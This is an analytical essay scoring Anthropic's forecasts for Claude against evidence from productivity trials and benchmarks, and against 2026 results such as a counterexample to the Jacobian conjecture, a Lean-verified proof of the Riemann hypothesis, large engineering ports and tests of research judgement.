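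That finding is a good reason to distrust self-reported gains, including the 50% from Anthropic's staff. Anthropic replied that its employees chose which tasks to give Claude, and tended not to use it in the conditions where METR had found a slowdown, such as large codebases the developer knew well. This is a fair point, though it also implies that Claude did not yet match experts in the areas they knew best.

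Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, and it published the results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because many developers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The experiment therefore missed some of the work where AI helped most. The slowdown measured in early 2025 is thus weak evidence about Opus 4.5.

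The test results differ mainly because the tasks were different. *GDPval* supplied the context in writing. In METR's trial, the developers knew much of the context but hadn't written it down, and explaining it to Claude took time. The *Remote Labor Index* included a lot of video, 3D and audio work, where Claude could produce a file but couldn't tell whether it looked or sounded right.

The standard of acceptance matters just as much, because a grader in *GDPval* could prefer one flawed report to another, but a client needs the whole project to be usable. If a project has ten parts and Claude does each one acceptably 80% of the time, all ten will be acceptable only about 11% of the time, assuming the failures are independent. A model can therefore do well on individual documents and still fail at most complete projects.

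### Work outside software

METR found that time horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for tasks that require looking at a screen and operating it were 40 to 100 times shorter. Applying that ratio to Opus 4.5's revised horizon gives roughly three to eight minutes. METR did not run this comparison on Opus 4.5, but the estimate suggests the forecast was far from coming true for much office work.

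Use was also concentrated in programming. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions Claude took through Anthropic's service for developers, and no other field made up more than a few per cent. Claude Code was a tool for programmers, though some people in other jobs used it for their work. Anthropic did not release Cowork, its product for delegating general office tasks to Claude, until January 2026, and then only as a research preview.

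### Scoring the four claims

For software, the claim of "hours" of work came true at 50% reliability but not at 80%. At 50%, Sonnet 4.5 was borderline in September, at almost exactly two hours, and Opus 4.5 clearly passed in November. The date holds if "in 2025" means by the end of the year, but the caption did not describe the product on sale in February.

"Independent" was partly right. Claude could work through a well-specified programming task alone and return the result for a person to review, but it could not reliably handle an open-ended problem without correction, and the people who built it rarely accepted its work unchecked. Its work was "expert-level" on many self-contained programming tasks when compared with that of a competent professional new to the project, but not yet in general code quality or on tasks that required knowing a large project well.

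Outside software development, the forecast mostly failed. *GDPval* is the best evidence in its favour. It shows Claude producing documents that took experts hours, at close to the experts' quality. That supports the forecast only for written work where someone else has gathered the material and defined the task. On complete freelance projects and most work done by operating ordinary software, Claude did not work independently or at an expert level for hours at a time in 2025.

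## The 2027 stage: what Claude had discovered by December 2026

In 2026 Claude began to produce results of the kind Anthropic had forecast for 2027. The clearest are a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. To fit the roadmap's 2027 caption, a result must be a breakthrough that would have taken a team years to find, and Claude, rather than the people directing it, must have found it.

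### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map takes a few numbers, adds and multiplies them in a fixed way, and returns the same number of new ones. Mathematicians want to know when they can undo such a map, which requires each output to come from exactly one input. The Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches space near each point. If the determinant isn't zero at a point, one can undo the map near that point. According to the Jacobian conjecture, which was 87 years old in 2026, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, one can undo the whole map.

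This is easy to prove with one variable, because a graph with a constant slope is a straight line, but nobody had found a proof or an exception with two or more.

On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted on X that the conjecture was false. According to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, he had found a counterexample using Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic had released in June. It takes three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*. If *u* stands for 1 + *xy*, the three outputs are:

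- *u*³*z* + *y*²*u*(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*xu*²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The determinant is −2 everywhere, so if the conjecture were true, no two inputs would share an output. But the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0), which anyone can check with a calculator.

In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao explained why the map looks like a miracle. The map has degree seven, so its Jacobian determinant could have had degree 18. Well over a thousand coefficients had to cancel exactly, but the map has only a few hundred coefficients to adjust. Tao thought a brute-force search was highly unlikely to find it.

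He also gave a simpler explanation of why it works. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. If the cubic has three different roots, it can be factored this way in three ways, because any of the roots could belong to the linear factor. Three inputs therefore share one output. But if the two factors have no root in common and change very slightly, it stays clear which root belongs to which factor. The multiplication can therefore be undone locally but not globally, which is what a counterexample needs. The remaining difficulty is that the pairs of factors have to form a space equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao showed by calculation that they do if one takes the right slice, but admitted that he had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation.

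The result was a breakthrough by any ordinary standard, although the two-dimensional case is still open. It is less clear that a team would have needed years to find it. Nobody had found a counterexample in 87 years, but Tao's explanation uses little beyond factoring cubics, and a team that happened to start there might have finished in weeks. Claude removed the need to search for that idea, and nobody can say how long the search would have taken.

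The map was probably Claude's own work. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirms with the proof checker Isabelle that the map is a counterexample. It also reports that Alpöge's announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude with work leading to the map. This suggests that people chose the problem and Claude supplied the decisive idea, though it leaves open how much guidance Claude had.

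### The Riemann hypothesis

Anthropic had also tried Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. In August a research version of Claude failed to prove it but made progress on a related problem, which Anthropic described as an unintended by-product of the original request. Scientific American wrote in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier, but three months later Alpöge and Claude had a proof of it.

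The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is about prime numbers, such as 7 and 13, which are divisible only by one and themselves. Primes become rarer among larger numbers, and a smooth formula closely predicts how many there are. Up to a trillion, there are about 37.6 billion primes, and the formula is off by only about 38,000. The size of such errors depends on where the zeta function equals zero. This function takes complex numbers, which one can picture as points on a plane, and Riemann proposed that all of its zeros, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that this would give the tightest possible limit on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. Up to a number *N*, the error would never be much more than the square root of *N*, or about a million when *N* is a trillion.

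Alpöge announced the proof on 20 November 2026 in a four-page note. He published the proof itself as 17 million lines of code in Lean, not as a paper. Lean is a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical proof. According to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026), a version in ordinary language had run to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge called it a "massive, unreadable travesty".

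By the next day, volunteers had checked the code. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, expressed full confidence in the proof and explained how they had ruled out the main ways it could fail. The code might have proved some other statement, so they compared its theorem with the version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, which experts had already vetted. Lean itself might have had a bug, so they also ran several independently written checkers. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

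Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic used Claude to cut the proof to about 76,000 lines and released a more readable edition of 300,000 lines. A day later, Rubinstein (2026) reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the compact version proved exactly the same theorems and passed all six checkers he ran on it. The theorems cover the original hypothesis and a generalised form of it.

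People do not yet understand the proof well. Rubinstein is writing a guide to it, which by 22 November had reached 265 pages and still relied on thirteen statements it did not prove outright. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three new results by how "digested" they were and put this one last. This matters to mathematicians because they want to know why a theorem is true, not only that it is. But the hypothesis is now proved, and the caption promised only solutions, not an understanding of them.

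In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) called the proof perhaps the most momentous event in the history of modern mathematics.

The evidence that people would have needed years is better for the Riemann hypothesis than for the Jacobian conjecture, because forecasters had predicted when it would be proved. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that forecasts on Metaculus pointed to 2035 just before the announcement and to the 2040s as recently as July. Many Metaculus users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Tao had recently suggested 2050 for a proof with AI's help. A team working without AI would presumably have needed longer.

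On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, a mathematician who had been working without AI. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), several people had used AI models to find problems in the draft within about eight hours.

### How much of the proof was Claude's

Alpöge wrote in his note that he had been trying to combine two quite different ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and that he guided Claude to the corresponding setting for the real problem. From there, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

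He gave one example in detail. Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis for function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. An argument by Stepanov uses multiplicity, the number of times a function vanishes at a point, which can be found by differentiating. Whole numbers cannot be differentiated, so the argument does not carry over directly. Alpöge and Claude imitated it with a chain of operations called theta lifts, each of which serves part of the purpose of multiplicity. For a sum over the numbers up to *X*, Claude suggested making the chain √*X* steps long, or a million steps when *X* is a trillion. Alpöge thought this one line would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs" and said there had been tens of such moments.

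His timeline of the final stretch starts on 6 October, when Anthropic's competitor OpenAI announced a result related to Stepanov's argument, and ends just under six weeks later, on 16 November, with the generalised hypothesis.

Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* judged that this result, unlike other recent ones from AI, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding it. The magazine had earlier drawn a contrast between Alpöge's months of repeated work with Claude and OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. A mathematician who blogs as Persiflage (2026) was less sure. *Initial Thoughts on RH* said that Alpöge had proved unusually good at getting new theorems out of AI, but that it was unclear how much of this was due to skill and how much to access to better models and more computing power.

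Alpöge works for Anthropic, so his praise of Claude calls for some caution. Still, he had a strong personal reason to claim more of the credit for the best-known problem in his field. If his account is right, he supplied the direction and Claude supplied many of the ideas that made it work, so neither came up with the decisive idea alone. The Jacobian counterexample is a smaller discovery but a clearer example of Claude's own work.

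OpenAI's models made comparable discoveries in the same months, including a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, so the 2027 stage describes the field, not just Claude.

### Engineering jobs that would have taken months

Claude's largest engineering jobs fit the caption less well. In one day at the payments company Stripe, it completed a code migration that would have taken a team over two months. That is a large saving, but the caption describes work that would take years, and migrating code is routine.

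The port of Claude to AMD chips was larger. Every kind of chip needs its own low-level software. In a video for investors transcribed by Willison (2026), Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said that supporting a new kind used to take dozens of engineers months, but that Claude Mythos had the model running on AMD chips in three days with "basically no human intervention". If the old way took 30 engineers four months, that was ten person-years of work.

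Anthropic gives another example from April 2026, when Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that it would have taken a person four years.

The companies involved had reasons to make these savings sound large. Even if the estimates are right, the jobs fall short of the 2027 stage because Claude did not discover anything. Anthropic's engineers had already made Claude run on three other families of chips and knew what success would look like, so the work, though long, required no new ideas.

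### Laboratory science and the Nobel prediction

By early December 2026, Claude had produced no laboratory result as important as the two mathematical ones. The closest outside mathematics is Anthropic's November statement that Claude Fable 5.2 had solved two open problems in black hole physics. This is impressive if the problems were important, but it is theoretical work, which Claude can do without waiting for an experiment. The caption doesn't mention laboratories, so the lack of a comparable laboratory result doesn't make it false, but the most important "challenging problems" Claude has solved so far have been theoretical.

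Jack Clark made a more demanding forecast in May 2026, when he predicted a Nobel-worthy discovery within a year. That prediction remains open until May 2027. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, so the Riemann proof would count only if "Nobel-worthy" refers to importance rather than eligibility for the prize. On a stricter reading, the discovery would have to be in physics, chemistry or medicine, and specialists would have to recognise its importance within months, although Nobel committees often take decades.

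### Why problems with checkable answers fell first

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often tell whether an answer is right. Developers can therefore train a model by rewarding correct answers, without paying an expert to grade each one. Automatic checking also helps when a model attempts the same problem many times. If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 5,000 attempts is over 99%, and the checker will pick it out. Without a checker, the user would have no good way to choose among 5,000 plausible answers.

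Checking also stops errors from accumulating. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would have almost no chance of getting through millions of lines of reasoning without a mistake. But if Lean rejects a faulty step, the agent can try again before building anything on it. The Jacobian counterexample was even easier to check, since a person could confirm it by hand.

Anthropic has measured the same advantage on a programming task with a fixed goal. The company asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model as much as possible, and automatic tests check that the code is correct. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

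The Jacobian map and the √*X* chain are strong evidence against nihaljn's argument that a model can fill gaps in existing knowledge but not pioneer. The blogger did allow an exception for models that learn by trial and reward, which looks well chosen because both results come from a field where that method works unusually well.

Researchers disagree about how far this will carry over. After the Riemann proof, the AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the methods should make AI very good at anything "you can definitely test", including improving AI itself. Williams thought the skill might not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, and that AI could solve the hardest problems there while still struggling to plan a wedding.

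### Choosing what to work on

Claude remained weakest at choosing problems, and people chose both of the mathematical ones. In June Anthropic reported that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained in its judgement about which goals to pursue. The company still thought people were better at deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. The caption mentions only solutions, so Claude can satisfy it by solving problems that people chose, but the word "pioneers" suggests that Claude would also choose problems itself.

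Anthropic argued that this gap may matter less than it seems. In its view, ideas that change the field of AI arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does very well. That may be true of AI research, but the caption is about breakthroughs, which are rare.

Claude's judgement has also been improving, at least on small decisions. Anthropic tested its models on 129 moments when its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, suggested a better next step than the researcher had 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Because Anthropic had picked moments when the person's choice left room for improvement, the trend between models is more informative than the comparison with people. A copy of Claude judged the suggestions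 and could see how each session had turned out.

Choosing the next step in an investigation is still easier than choosing what to investigate. In another Anthropic project, from April 2026, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much of a performance gap they could close. Two researchers had closed 23% of it in about a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000. Their method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules.
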